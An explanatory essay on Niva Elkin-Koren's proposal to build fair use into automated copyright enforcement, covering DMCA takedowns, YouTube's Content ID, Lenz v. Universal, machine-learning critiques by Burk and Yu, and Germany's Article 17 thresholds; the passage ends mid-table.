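# "Fair Use by Design" and the Haifa Center for Law and Technology: can a flexible legal standard be built into an algorithm?

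## The Haifa center and the problem of automated copyright enforcement

In United States copyright law, fair use lets people use protected works without permission for purposes such as criticism, teaching and news reporting. Courts apply it by weighing the facts of each case. But most copyright disputes on the internet never reach a court, because rights holders and platforms handle them with software. One program finds and reports a suspected copy, and another removes it. In *Fair Use by Design*, Niva Elkin-Koren (2017) argued that fair use could keep its role only if engineers built it into that software.

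Elkin-Koren was then director of the Haifa Center for Law and Technology, a research center in the University of Haifa's Faculty of Law. The center describes itself as the first in Israel to study how law and technology interact. It began its activities in 1999 and the university approved it as a center in 2003, according to *Israel*, a page by Creative Commons, which works with the center on Israeli versions of its licences. Elkin-Koren was founding director from 2003 to 2019, according to her *Curriculum Vitae*. In 2020 she became a professor at Tel Aviv University, where she directs the Shamgar Center for Digital Law and Innovation. Daniel Benoliel now runs the Haifa center, according to its *People* page.

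According to its *About Us* page, the center aims to promote research on technology and intellectual property, and to prepare the ground for legislation by bringing scholars together with policymakers and businesses. Much of its recent work concerns AI. Its *AI and Law* page lists an article in which Benoliel and Dalit Ken-Dror Feldman argue that high-risk AI needs proof of reliability more than explanations of how it works. In another, Tal Zarsky and Jane Bambauer find current rules about fairness in AI too vague and ask for clearer ones. Their argument raises the old legal question of how much lawmakers should settle in advance.

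### Rules, standards and the four factors

A speed limit is a rule. Lawmakers set the number in advance, and a driver or a roadside camera can check a car's speed against it. "Drive reasonably for the conditions" is a standard, and someone has to look at the rain, the traffic and the bend in the road to decide what it means in a given case. Rules are easy to apply and their results are easy to predict, but they work badly in situations their drafters did not foresee. Standards adapt to such situations but require someone to judge each case.

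Fair use is a standard. Section 107 of the Copyright Act of 1976 tells courts to consider four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or serves nonprofit education;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how substantial that part is in relation to the whole;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

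The section sets no weights or thresholds for the four factors. For example, William Fisher, a law professor at Harvard, included about 45 seconds of a song and another 15 seconds of a cover version in a 24-minute lecture on copyright. The first factor favours him because the lecture was intended for nonprofit distance learning. The second leans against him because copyright protects creative works, such as songs, more strongly than factual ones. The third depends on how much he used, and 45 seconds is a modest share of most songs, though it could be the most memorable part. The fourth favours him because hardly anyone would watch a law lecture instead of buying the music. Most lawyers would expect Fisher to win, but Elkin-Koren reports that the lecture was taken down after Sony Music made a copyright claim.

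### Notice and takedown

The procedure behind such removals comes from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. The act gives platforms a "safe harbor", or immunity from liability for infringing material their users upload, if they promptly remove material when a rights holder complains.

Notice and takedown begins when the rights holder, or an agent, sends the platform a notice that identifies the material and states a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law authorises the use. The platform then takes the material down. The user may respond with a counter-notice, which must include the user's signature, name, address and phone number, a description of the removed material, a statement under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, and consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court. If the rights holder does not report within ten to fourteen days that it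 has filed a lawsuit, the platform must restore the material or risk liability to the user.

Congress designed the notice-and-takedown procedure for people who write letters. Rights holders soon hired specialist agencies that use programs to search the web and file notices automatically, and platforms responded with their own programs. In 2015 Google received 558 million requests to remove addresses from its search results, which Elkin-Koren cited as evidence of an overwhelming volume. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"* reports that Google Search processed more than five billion requests in 2025. A single agency, Link-Busters, which works for book publishers, reported over 3.2 billion of the addresses. Google removed about 54 percent of the total and took no action on roughly 3 percent because it spotted a problem. Another 35 percent were not yet in its index, and Google blocked them in advance.

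Counter-notices are the act's main protection for users, and Elkin-Koren gives several reasons why few people send them. A search engine has no duty to tell the owner of a page that it has dropped the link, so the owner may not know there is a removal to contest. The form is difficult to complete without a lawyer. It also gives the user's personal details to the rights holder, and some rights holders have published such details. A user who misrepresents the facts may owe damages, although the same penalty applies to rights holders, at least in principle.

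Contesting a removal can fail even when the user's case is strong. In October 2026 Media Nov Records, a company that fills YouTube with AI-generated videos, claimed the musician Samantha Shokin's recording of "Bre Petrunko", a nineteenth-century Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns. YouTube removed the video, put a strike on her channel and rejected both of her appeals, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). The company dropped the claim within minutes of an email from a reporter at 404 Media. It did not own what it claimed, so the case raised no question of fair use, which ought to be harder to check than ownership.

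### Content ID

YouTube also runs Content ID, a system launched in 2007 that goes beyond what the DMCA requires. Rights holders supply audio or video recordings, called reference files, and declare what they own, in which countries, and what YouTube should do with matches. Software reduces each recording to a fingerprint, a compact description of its sound or image, and compares every new upload with the stored collection. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, a preliminary draft by Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026), describes in detail how Content ID checks music in two passes. The software first looks for the same recording. If it finds none, it compares melodies, so it can catch a new performance of an old tune. YouTube then blocks the video, tracks its audience, or places advertisements and passes on the revenue, depending on which policy the rights holder chose.

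Very little of this bears on fair use. A fingerprint can show that Fisher's lecture contains 45 seconds of a song, which is part of the evidence on the third factor, but it gives no information about why he played them.

YouTube processed 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims in 2025, 14 percent more than the year before, according to its transparency report as summarised in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Only 4,454 rights holders used the system, but they accounted for 99.48 percent of all copyright actions on the site. In over 90 percent of the claims, the rights holder chose to leave the video up and take the advertising money. A Content ID claim differs from a DMCA takedown and usually does not affect the uploader's channel or account, according to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*.

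Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of the 2025 claims, or 0.51 percent, and won 67.42 percent of those disputes. Platforms can cite the low dispute rate as evidence that the system rarely errs, while critics can cite the uploaders' success rate as evidence that it errs often and that most victims don't file disputes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, was unpersuaded by similar figures YouTube published for 2021 and pointed out that dissatisfied creators have nowhere else to go.

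People who dispute a claim probably have the best cases, so their success rate cannot be applied to the 99.49 percent of claims that go undisputed. A successful dispute is also not a legal ruling. Arnórsson and colleagues note that uploaders typically win because the rights holder releases the claim or lets the 30-day deadline pass. If the rights holder upholds the claim, the uploader can appeal, and the rights holder must then file a formal takedown request to maintain it. An uploader who loses at that stage loses the video and receives a strike, which is a good reason to stop earlier. Judges hear almost none of these disputes. In 2025, only 10,698 claims reached the point where YouTube restored the video and left the rights holder to sue, and fewer than 1 percent of those led to a lawsuit.

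Users object more often when the stakes are higher. They filed just over 267,000 counter-notices, contesting 9.9 percent of the removals requested through YouTube's public webform. Anyone can use the webform, and it attracts more abuse. YouTube's reviewers judged over 6 percent of the requests to be likely false claims of ownership.

### What researchers found in the notices

In a study at Haifa, *Behind the Scenes of Online Copyright Enforcement*, Sharon Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren classified a random sample of 10,000 removal requests that Google received over six months about sites in Israel's .il domain. Only 34 percent involved copyright. The other 66 percent objected to material as inaccurate, defamatory or misleading. These objections resembled requests under the European "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to drop certain links about them. Israeli law had not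 recognised such a right.

About 6,500 of the requests, or 65 percent, came from one sender. The study shows that a single determined party can turn a copyright procedure into a general tool for removing unwelcome pages. But the 34 percent figure depends heavily on that sender's habits, so it is weak evidence of what rights holders ordinarily do.

Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield used a similar method in the United States, in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016). They too found a dominant sender, responsible for 53 percent of the requests about Google's image search. They also found that 7.3 percent of takedown requests raised a potential fair use defence, though a court would have rejected some of those defences. At 558 million requests a year, even one wrongful removal per hundred requests would mean more than five million wrongful removals annually.

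Elkin-Koren acknowledges that both studies have a gap, because researchers can count notices but not the videos that a filter stopped before anyone saw them. She and Maayan Perel, a fellow legal scholar, addressed this difficulty in their work together. *Accountability in Algorithmic Copyright Enforcement* (2016) examined how the public might hold these systems to account. In *Black Box Tinkering* (2017), they argued that disclosure by platforms would not be enough, partly because outsiders would get more information than they could process. They wanted outsiders to experiment by feeding a system test material and recording what it does.

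Arnórsson and colleagues have since done this to Content ID on a large scale. They uploaded recordings and compositions to YouTube and compared its decisions with the copyright status of the music. The matching was generally accurate, but the system flagged nearly half of the uploads that it should have left alone, often because the rights information was incomplete or unverified. YouTube does not ask rights holders when a copyright expires, so a claim can remain in place after the copyright has ended. The system also flagged about 90 percent of works from major labels and only about half of the rest. Better matching would not have prevented these errors, and determining whether a copyright exists is far simpler than determining whether a use is fair.

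### *Lenz v. Universal*

The leading case on fair use and takedown notices began in 2007, when Stephanie Lenz uploaded a 29-second home video of her two toddlers dancing in the family kitchen to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". Universal Music sent YouTube a takedown notice, and YouTube removed the video, then restored it after Lenz had sent two counter-notices. She then sued Universal under the section of the DMCA that makes a sender liable for knowing misrepresentation. An employee at Universal's publishing arm, not an automated system, had searched YouTube for Prince songs and reviewed the videos, under guidelines that did not mention fair use.

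The legal issue was whether a rights holder must consider fair use before stating the good-faith belief that every notice requires. Universal argued that fair use is only a defence for the accused to raise later in court. In 2015 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit disagreed. It held that the law authorises fair use, so a rights holder has to consider it before sending a notice.

The court then made the duty easy to satisfy. The majority applied a subjective test based on what the sender actually believed. A sender who considers fair use and reaches an unreasonable conclusion is not liable if the belief is sincere, although one who merely pays "lip service" to the duty can be. On Elkin-Koren's reading, Judge Milan Smith, who dissented in part, thought that good faith requires considering the four factors and that ignoring them might be enough for liability.

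A test of sincere belief makes sense for an individual employee, but it is harder to apply to a company whose program sends millions of notices that no employee reads. In its 2015 opinion, the court addressed this problem without formally ruling on it, suggesting that algorithms could be an acceptable way to consider fair use. It gave the example of a program that picks out videos whose picture and sound both match the same copyrighted work and which consist almost entirely of that work. People would review the videos the program could not sort.

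In March 2016 the court issued an amended opinion without that passage. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, and the parties settled the following year. The amended opinion kept the duty to consider fair use but left open whether a program can perform it. Elkin-Koren thought a program would have to, because thousands of low-paid reviewers working case by case would make the procedure impractical.

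## Elkin-Koren's proposal: software that scores fair use, courts that check the software

Elkin-Koren argues that there are too many notices for people to assess fair use before each removal, so a check that keeps pace with automated enforcement must also be automated. She adds that automation has reversed copyright's default. Material used to stay available until someone proved that it infringed, but now material that a program detects disappears unless the rights holder has authorised it.

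Elkin-Koren answers the objection that software should not make legal judgements by arguing that it already does. Courts decide whether one work copies another by asking if the two are "substantially similar", which is also a flexible standard. Enforcement programs apply a crude version of it whenever they report a match, and they often get it wrong. A program that estimated fair use would at least make some errors in the user's favour, though she calls it only "a partial fix". This is the best part of her case, because without a program's flawed assessment, fair use would usually not be assessed at all.

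### Values in design

The idea that design can regulate behaviour as law does was about twenty years old when Elkin-Koren wrote. In the 1990s the legal scholar Joel Reidenberg used the term "Lex Informatica" for technical standards that settle questions of policy, and Lawrence Lessig coined the phrase "code is law". Software that blocks copying, for example, controls users more reliably than a statute does. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote about bias in computer systems, called on designers to build values into a device from the start. The best-known result is privacy by design, which Ontario's privacy commissioner adopted. Since 2018, European data protection law has required organisations to build safeguards into systems that process personal data.

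In copyright, rights holders were the first to use design in this way. Dan Burk and Julie Cohen (2001), in *Fair Use Infrastructure for Rights Management Systems*, warned that companies could effectively write their own copyright statute in code by locking digital works against all copying, fair or not. Elkin-Koren wants to use design to protect users. Her task is harder than much of privacy engineering because section 107 contains no instruction as specific as "delete a record after 30 days."

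### Proxies for the four factors

In the simplest version of her proposal, programmers turn each fair use factor into rules, give it a weight and work out from the case law how the factors interact. A program cannot directly measure a person's purpose or a future loss of sales, so it would use proxies, meaning measurable facts that tend to accompany them.

A domain name ending in .edu or .gov would suggest an educational or government user. The program could also check outside registers or the label an uploader chose for the work. It would treat advertisements as a sign of commercial use, and commercial use as a sign of market harm, the fourth factor. For the third factor, it could give a higher fair use score when similarity is below 10 percent. Elkin-Koren is less sure about transformative use, the courts' term for a use that gives the original a new purpose or meaning. She suggests looking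 for differences in purpose between the two works but admits that this may miss legal nuances.

Fisher's lecture on copyright shows how such proxies can go wrong. Every lecture on YouTube has YouTube's domain name, so the domain doesn't show whether a university or a record shop uploaded it. His 45 seconds of music make up 3 percent of the lecture but a quarter of a three-minute song. Section 107 measures the portion against the copyrighted work, so he would fail the 10 percent test. Advertisements are also misleading, because a rights holder who claims a video through Content ID can place them on it.

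Software can reasonably lower a fair use score when someone copies a whole work or makes money from it, but neither should decide the matter, because courts have found fair use in many such cases. Barton Beebe, a law professor at New York University, coded the reported federal opinions from 1978 to 2019 that made substantial use of the four-factor test. Among those that settled the issue and survived appeal, 41.2 percent of the 148 that concerned the copying of an entire work found fair use, as did 36.9 percent of the 233 that classed the use as commercial.

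### The feasibility objection and the turn to machine learning

Burk and Cohen had considered coding fair use into digital locks and rejected the idea. They wrote that it would demand "a bewildering degree of complexity and an impossible level of prescience". Programmers would have to foresee every kind of use and how a court would treat it. Fair use also responds to changing conditions, while code is relatively static.

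Other sceptics agreed. The computer scientist Edward Felten wrote in 2003 that a system that always got fair use right would be a "judge on a chip", which was infeasible with the technology of the day. Mark Lemley, a law professor, argued in 2007 that image-matching software would never be able to tell whether a picture was a fair use. Peter Yu's *Can Algorithms Promote Fair Use?* (2020) collects these objections and cites an experiment in which three teams of programmers translated part of New York's traffic law into code and produced different versions. Programmers will surely also disagree about how to code fair use, whose four factors have no fixed weights.

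Elkin-Koren replies that nobody needs to write the rules down, because a machine-learning program could learn from past decisions to classify new uses as fair or infringing. In supervised training, people tell the program what to look for, and she suggests using the features and groupings that scholars have found in the case law. In unsupervised training, the program looks for clusters of similar cases by itself, though someone would still have to identify which clusters courts had treated as fair. Either way, engineers could retrain the program as new rulings arrived, which is her answer to the complaint that code is static.

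Machine learning handles complexity well because a program can weigh hundreds of features that no programmer could combine by hand. It is less helpful for anticipating new kinds of use, because a program can learn from a ruling only after a court has made it. The program would therefore assess the first examples of a new use by the patterns of older ones.

She also points out that doctors, banks and courts already rely on algorithms in matters she considers far more complex than fair use. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a bank can correct its model once it learns whether borrowers repaid, but nobody learns whether an upload was fair unless a judge rules on it. Her courtroom example is software that scores the risk that an offender will commit another crime, and the ProPublica investigation she cites for it reported racial bias in the scores.

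### What the courts would do

The program would estimate the probability that a use is fair and leave the decision to others. Elkin-Koren proposes a two-tier review: software screens all the material, and people examine the cases it flags as inconclusive. A rights holder should send no notice when the probability is near 100 percent, and may send one when it is zero. But she asks what should happen at 34 or 69 percent. Rights holders would have to choose a cut-off, and courts would have to decide which scores support a good-faith belief that a use is unauthorised.

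At present, courts judge one use at a time, after the event. Under her proposal, they would examine the system, including its procedures, its error rate and when it sends a case to a person. Judges often could not read the rules inside a trained model, so they would compare its results with courts' decisions and set an acceptable error rate. They might also approve a system before a rights holder used it. A rights holder with a reasonable system could then have a good-faith belief that a use was infringing, even if a court later found it fair.

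An uploader in that position could still get the video restored but could not recover damages for the mistaken notice. In exchange, a system that a court had inspected would give every uploader some protection. Whether this is a good trade depends on how strict the inspection is. *Lenz* protects a rights holder whose belief is sincere but unreasonable, so requiring the software to be reasonable would help users. If approval of the software merely gave rights holders a second way to show good faith, users would gain much less.

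### Rules inside a standard

Judges would need general principles to check a system against, and not all judges think fair use allows them. Academic publishers sued Georgia State University over 75 excerpts in its electronic course reserves. The trial court held that a nonprofit university could copy up to 10 percent of a book, or one chapter. In *Cambridge University Press v. Patton* (2014), the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit rejected this benchmark and required an analysis of each work. The trial judge then reviewed the 48 remaining claims individually and found 41 of the uses fair.

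In *Rulifying Fair Use* (2017), Elkin-Koren and Orit Fischman-Afori argue that the appeals court was wrong to treat rules and standards as exclusive alternatives. They see the two as ends of a continuum, along which courts move the law in both directions. The Copyright Act gives owners the exclusive right to reproduce a work, which looks like a rule, but one court made it more like a standard by holding that a copy lasting 1.2 seconds in a computer's memory did not count, without saying how long would be long enough. The act also protects "original" works without defining the word, and the Supreme Court made that standard more like a rule by holding that effort alone does not make a work original.

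The authors borrow the legal scholar Michael Coenen's distinction between "mandatory" standards, which require courts to start afresh in every case, and "permissive" standards, which let courts develop subsidiary rules. The authors argue that Congress made fair use permissive, because it took the four factors from judges' decisions and did not forbid judges from refining them further. A court could then adopt a 10 percent guideline for universities and still depart from it when the facts required it.

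Guidelines of this kind have a poor record, however. Burk and Cohen recall that educators, librarians and publishers agreed on guidelines for classroom photocopying in 1976. These groups meant the guidelines as a minimum that was always safe, but copyright owners, users and even some courts came to treat them as the maximum. Software could make the problem worse by enforcing the limit automatically. The two-tier design could avoid this if a program may use a threshold only to clear an upload and must send anything above it to a person.

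*Taking Users' Rights to the Next Level* (2014), an earlier paper by the same two authors, proposed that courts judge a user partly by whether the user had reasonably complied with a code of best practice, such as one drawn up by teachers or filmmakers. This would have protected people who copy. *Fair Use by Design* applies similar reasoning to protect rights holders who send notices, with an approved program in place of the code of practice.

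### How predictable are fair use rulings?

A program can learn from past cases only if they follow a pattern. Elkin-Koren relies on statistical studies suggesting that fair use cases do, although lawyers long regarded them as unpredictable. Beebe first analysed 306 opinions from 215 cases, and his update covers 579 opinions from 435 cases. From 2006 to 2019, appeals courts reversed the lower court in 27.3 percent of their majority opinions on fair use, and 6.8 percent of those opinions drew a dissent. Neither rate is unusual for federal civil cases.

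The fourth factor, market harm, matches the outcome most closely. Judges found that it weighed against fair use in 169 of the opinions that settled the issue, and they rejected the defence in all but three of those. They found that it favoured fair use in 154 and accepted the defence in all but nine. The ruling on market harm therefore matched the outcome in about 96 percent of these opinions.

An enforcement program would not have a finding of market harm to work from, because that finding is part of the judge's reasoning. Beebe describes the fourth factor, market harm, as a "metafactor" in which courts combine their views on the other three. It is much easier to predict a ruling from the judge's findings than from a video.

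*Predicting Fair Use* (Matthew Sag, 2012) came closer to the program's task by using facts that the parties could see before trial. Sag coded more than 280 district court cases decided between 1978 and 2011 and found new evidence that transformative use matters. He also found that defendants did better when the copyright owner was an individual and worse when it was a corporation. Beebe's later data show the same pattern. It would help a program predict outcomes, but the statute contains no instruction to favour people who copy from individuals. A court inspecting the software would have to decide whether the program may rely on a fact that no judge would give as a reason.

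Ordinary uploads may not resemble these cases. People seldom pay for a federal lawsuit over a home video. Of the 25 district court opinions on fair use in 2018, 18 concerned photographs, so a program trained on them would learn little about songs playing in the background of home videos. Some defendants also raise hopeless fair use defences because doing so costs little. Sag himself advised caution in drawing conclusions from written opinions.

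The difference affects the scores directly. About 40 percent of the opinions in Beebe's data found fair use, whereas 7.3 percent of the takedown requests in the American study of notices even raised a potential fair use defence. Suppose that a program trained on the court cases gives an upload a 69 percent chance of being fair. Bayes' rule converts the odds from one population to the other:

(0.69 / 0.31) × (0.073 / 0.927) ÷ (0.40 / 0.60) ≈ 0.26

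Odds of 0.26 to 1 are a probability of about 21 percent. By the same calculation, a score of 34 percent falls to about 6 percent. The correction assumes that both fair and infringing uses on platforms resemble their counterparts in court. If they don't, engineers would need a large sample of ordinary uploads that lawyers had already judged. If a court set a minimum score without asking where the training data came from, the number would mean almost nothing.

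### Language models

Large language models can read a description of a dispute and discuss all four factors without hand-coded proxies, which removes one of the older obstacles. But no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how accurately they predict fair use rulings.

The closest work is a prototype by Ho, Colby and Fisher (2025), described in *Incorporating Legal Structure in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Fisher is the William Fisher whose lecture was taken down. The program, meant to help people who receive takedown notices, searches 209 fair use cases for relevant precedents, then has a language model analyse the dispute factor by factor. The search ranks each precedent by a weighted sum of its textual similarity to the dispute, how much other opinions cite it and the authority of the court that decided it.

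They tried it on 20 copyright complaints that no court had resolved. With equal weights, the average score for citation influence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.213, compared with 0.026 for a search by text alone. Average textual similarity fell from 0.753 to 0.521. The precedents the program found were more influential but less like the dispute, and the researchers acknowledge that this could make the legal analysis worse. Without rulings to compare against, they could not test whether the program's conclusions were right. They also found that it could be overconfident when a user gave only a vague description. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much weaker model than those now available, so their results are a poor guide to what current models could do.

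Older research on other courts gives a rough comparison. According to a review in *DRAssist* (2025), one program used word patterns in judgments to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with an average accuracy of 75 percent. Another correctly predicted 83 percent of individual votes on the US Supreme Court, but it was given the other eight justices' votes.

### A worked example

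Suppose that rights holders prepare 1,000,000 notices and that 7.3 percent of them concern fair uses. This is a high estimate, because some of the potential defences in the American study would have failed in court. Suppose also that a program correctly classifies 90 percent of the fair uses and 90 percent of the others, and that a person reviews everything it flags as possibly fair.

| | Flagged for review | Not flagged | Total |
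|---|---|---|---|
| Fair uses | 65,700 | 7,300 | 73,000 |
| Other uses | 92,700 | 834,300 | 927,000 |
| Total | 158,400 | 841,600 | 1,000,000 |

If the reviewers make no mistakes, the number of fair uses wrongly removed falls from 73,000, when every notice is sent unexamined, to 7,300. This supports Elkin-Koren's claim that an imperfect program could do a lot of good. But most of the uses the program flags are not fair, because even a small error rate produces many false alarms when nine in ten notices don't involve fair use.

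The reviewers' workload also grows with the number of notices. At the same rates, the five billion requests that Google Search processed in 2025 would result in 792 million cases for human review. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 33,000 people working full time. A program that was right 99 percent of the time on each class would roughly halve the number of reviews and miss a tenth as many fair uses.

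A court would need to limit the share of fair uses that a program may miss, separately from its overall error rate. A program that never flagged anything would classify 92.7 percent of the million notices correctly, making it more accurate overall than the 90 percent program, but it would miss every fair use. Rights holders would also have a reason to prefer it, since they would presumably pay for the reviews, while the missed fair uses would harm uploaders.

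## The case against, and the proposals in between

Dan Burk, who with Cohen rejected coded fair use in 2001, doubts that any program could apply the doctrine, even one built in good faith. By the time he published *Algorithmic Fair Use* in 2019, programmers using machine learning no longer had to write the four factors as rules, and he accepted that a neural network might find patterns in past rulings. But he argued that matching patterns is not legal judgement, and that the public and the courts would come to mistake one for the other.

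### Patterns and hidden choices

Drawing on the computer scientist Bill Smart, Burk points out that a "face detector" actually detects pixel values that often accompanied faces in its training pictures. A fair use program would similarly detect numerical patterns that often accompanied findings of fair use in its training cases. A person still has to decide whether a pattern means anything. In one well-known exercise, the S&P 500 share index closely tracked butter production in Bangladesh, and nothing in the figures showed that this was a coincidence.

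Elkin-Koren could reply that she wanted only a probability from the program. Yu wonders whether society might accept automated decisions that closely match those of judges, even if the program reaches them by a different method. That could work for routine cases, but it would help much less with a use unlike any in the training cases, where a judge would have to reason from the purposes of copyright.

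The people who build the program also make policy choices that look technical. To estimate market harm, they have to model the market and decide which data to include. They can count the words or pixels someone copied, but they must also decide how much that number matters. Burk grants that judges' reasoning is never fully transparent either, but he objects that judges answer to the public while software engineers are largely invisible.

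Even a plain speed limit leaves room for such choices. In the traffic-law experiment that Yu cites, Lisa Shay and colleagues gave 52 programmers the same speed limits and the same record of a car's speed during a commute. Each wrote a program to issue tickets. Some programs issued none, while others issued one for every reading above the limit. The programmers had to decide, for example, whether a driver who speeds for a mile has committed one offence or hundreds. Those who worked from a legally reviewed specification agreed more closely, though not completely. The experiment supports Burk's argument, but it also suggests a remedy, since a court or regulator could write and publish the specification.

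### Who builds it, and who checks it

Burk then asks who would have the money and motive to build a fair use program. Rights holders might, to show good faith, and so might platforms, to justify their decisions. He thinks users would be far less likely to take any part in the design.

He thinks human review would not fix this. A program can pass an infringing copy as fair, which hurts rights holders, or reject a fair use, which hurts the public. Someone would have to check every decision to catch both kinds of error, which would eliminate the savings from automation. Companies would presumably look for the errors that cost them money.

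He is right that nobody can correct every error without checking every decision, but estimating the number of errors takes far fewer checks. In the earlier example, the program left 841,600 notices unflagged, 7,300 of them wrongly. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about 87 of these errors, give or take 18. A court could therefore enforce a limit on missed fair uses, although most of the 7,300 uploaders would still lose their videos.

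Burk doubts that outsiders could audit a program before its release. Companies protect their code as a trade secret, judges lack the expertise to read it, and even experts often cannot tell what a trained model has learned. When Google's image software labelled pictures of Black people as "gorillas", its engineers could not find the cause and blocked the label instead. These are good reasons not to rely on reading the code, but they matter less for an audit that compares the program's results with lawyers' answers on the same cases, as long as the company must grant access.

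### How software becomes the norm

Burk's main worry is that people would adapt to the program until its version of fair use became the accepted one. His historical evidence is the 1976 guidelines for classroom photocopying, under which teachers could copy a complete poem of less than 250 words, or up to 250 words of a longer one. For prose, they could copy a whole article of less than 2,500 words, or an excerpt of up to 1,000 words or 10 percent of the work, whichever was less, though the excerpt limit was never below 500 words.

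Congress never enacted these numbers, but employers and professional societies advised people to stay within them because a word count is easier to follow than a four-factor test. Copyright owners cited them in lawsuits as the boundary of fair use, and some courts adopted them. Burk expects software to have an even stronger effect. He calls the change inevitable, which goes too far, since an appeals court in the Georgia State case rejected a 10 percent benchmark for universities. But that ruling came 38 years after the guidelines, and only because publishers had sued.

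His recent example is Tony Zhou, who made educational video essays about film for the YouTube channel *Every Frame a Painting*. Zhou knew that a video could meet the criteria for fair use and still trigger Content ID. He spent about a week privately uploading clips to see which ones the system flagged, then edited his videos to get past the filter. Those tests determined the length of his clips, the order of the shots, the sound mix and the pacing, and no one had decided what fair use required.

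### Warhol and the problem of changing law

Courts also keep changing fair use, and Burk expects software to diverge from it whether or not engineers update the program. A program that is never updated would keep applying the law as it stood when it was trained, while updates would change the program's behaviour in ways the engineers did not intend, because new code and data would interact with the rest of the system. Elkin-Koren proposed retraining the program on new rulings to keep it current. Yu accepts that the program would always lag behind the law but points out that users and enforcement staff don't follow every new decision either.

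The Supreme Court provided a test in 2023, in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*. Lynn Goldsmith had photographed the musician Prince in 1981, and Andy Warhol based a series of portraits on one of her pictures. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed a portrait to the publisher Condé Nast for a magazine cover. The foundation argued that the use was transformative because Warhol had given the photograph a new meaning. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that the first factor, the purpose and character of the use, favoured Goldsmith. It reasoned that because the licence was commercial and both pictures served much the same purpose, illustrating magazine stories about Prince, a new meaning was not enough by itself.

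Simple retraining would handle this badly. Beebe's study covers 579 opinions, and *Warhol* would add one. A program that gave every ruling equal weight would produce nearly the same scores as before, even though *Warhol* binds every federal court and weakens older opinions that relied heavily on new meaning. Lawyers would have to identify those opinions and decide how much each should still count. Engineers could then retrain the program and test it on a fixed set of decided cases to catch the unintended changes that worry Burk. Retraining can keep a program reasonably current, but new rulings do not update it automatically, contrary to what Elkin-Koren's account suggested.

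In *Warhol*, the Court ruled only on the magazine licence and expressed no view on whether Warhol could make or exhibit the portraits. The same image might therefore be fair use in a museum but not on a magazine cover, and a program that compares two image files would not detect the difference.

### What happens without automation

Zhou was adapting to a system with no fair use test, so keeping fair use out of the software does not stop the software from influencing creators. Burk concedes that omitting fair use from enforcement algorithms "likely means the de facto loss of the fair use exception", except for the few people who can afford to fight in court.

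He still rejects the remedy because he thinks a poor automated version of fair use could displace the legal doctrine. Scoring an upload as 34 percent likely to be fair use would encourage people, including judges, to treat the score as a legal opinion.

The classroom guidelines show that this danger is real, but teachers who ignored them could still make copies and defend those copies later under the four factors. When a filter blocks a video, the uploader usually gets no such assessment. Yu therefore asks whether automated fair use would make worse decisions than the present system, or make bad ones more often. Even a crude test is an improvement for a lawful video that software would otherwise remove. Burk's objection has more force if courts start using the program's scores to decide cases they would once have examined themselves.

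### Yu's middle position

Yu would have software protect the lawful uses it can recognise and leave the rest to courts, a division he first proposed in 2006. This minimum set of protected uses would grow as technology improved. The software's decisions would be provisional until a court ruled.

In Yu's example, a platform publishes an upload if the probability of fair use is above 75 percent and blocks it if the probability is below 50 percent. Between those figures, the platform holds any revenue in escrow for six months or a year. If a court later finds infringement, the money goes to the copyright holder. Yu stresses that lawmakers could choose other thresholds.

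Escrow works well for videos that earn money but means little for a home video that earns nothing. The thresholds also depend on the data used to train the program. Correcting for the difference between court cases and takedown requests, as described earlier, would lower a score of 75 percent to about 26 percent. To publish only uploads with a true probability of fair use above 75 percent, the platform would need a cut-off near 96 percent. Blocking everything below 50 percent is also hard to reconcile with Yu's own principle, because a low score may only mean that the program has failed to recognise an unusual use.

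Yu is more optimistic than Burk about the evidence that machines could collect. Burk doubted that a program could find the "heart" of a work, which matters under the third factor because copying a short but central passage can count against the user. Yu suggests looking at the passages that Kindle readers highlight most, or the scenes that Netflix viewers replay. These data are useful evidence of what audiences like, but a popular passage is not necessarily central.

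Yu also wants a neutral, representative body to supervise development, and a certification process so that several programs can compete. Auditors would regularly check the training data and the results as well as the code. He acknowledges that this would need new legislation, because trade secret and computer crime laws can prevent outsiders from inspecting such systems.

### Germany's thresholds

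Germany adopted something close to Yu's division in 2021, using fixed limits instead of probabilities. Its platform copyright act implements Article 17 of a 2019 European directive, which makes large sharing platforms directly liable for infringing uploads. To avoid liability, platforms must make "best efforts" to obtain licences and to block works that rights holders have identified. They must also remove material after a notice and try to keep it from returning. These measures must not prevent lawful uploads, but Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Germany attempts to square the circle in its implementation of Article 17* (2021) points out that the directive sets no penalty for platforms that block lawful material, which encourages them to block when in doubt.

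German law lists permitted uses, such as quotation and parody, rather than setting a general fair use standard. Filters have as much trouble recognising these uses as they do fair use, so the act requires platforms to presume that some uploads are lawful. According to Brieske and Peukert's *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect?*, such an upload must contain less than half of another person's work (images may be used whole) and combine it with other content. It must also be a "minor use", or the user must flag it as legally permitted.

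A minor use earns little or no money and stays within 15 seconds of film or video, 15 seconds of audio, 160 characters of text or 125 kilobytes of an image.

| Upload that matches a rights holder's file | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| Matched material alone, or half or more of a work other than an image | Block it |
| Mixed content within the limits for minor use | Publish it and inform the rights holder |
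| Mixed content above those limits, but less than half of the work or a whole image | Block it unless the user flags it as lawful |
| Minor or flagged use that a trusted rights holder says causes substantial economic harm, after a person has reviewed it | Block it until the complaint is settled |

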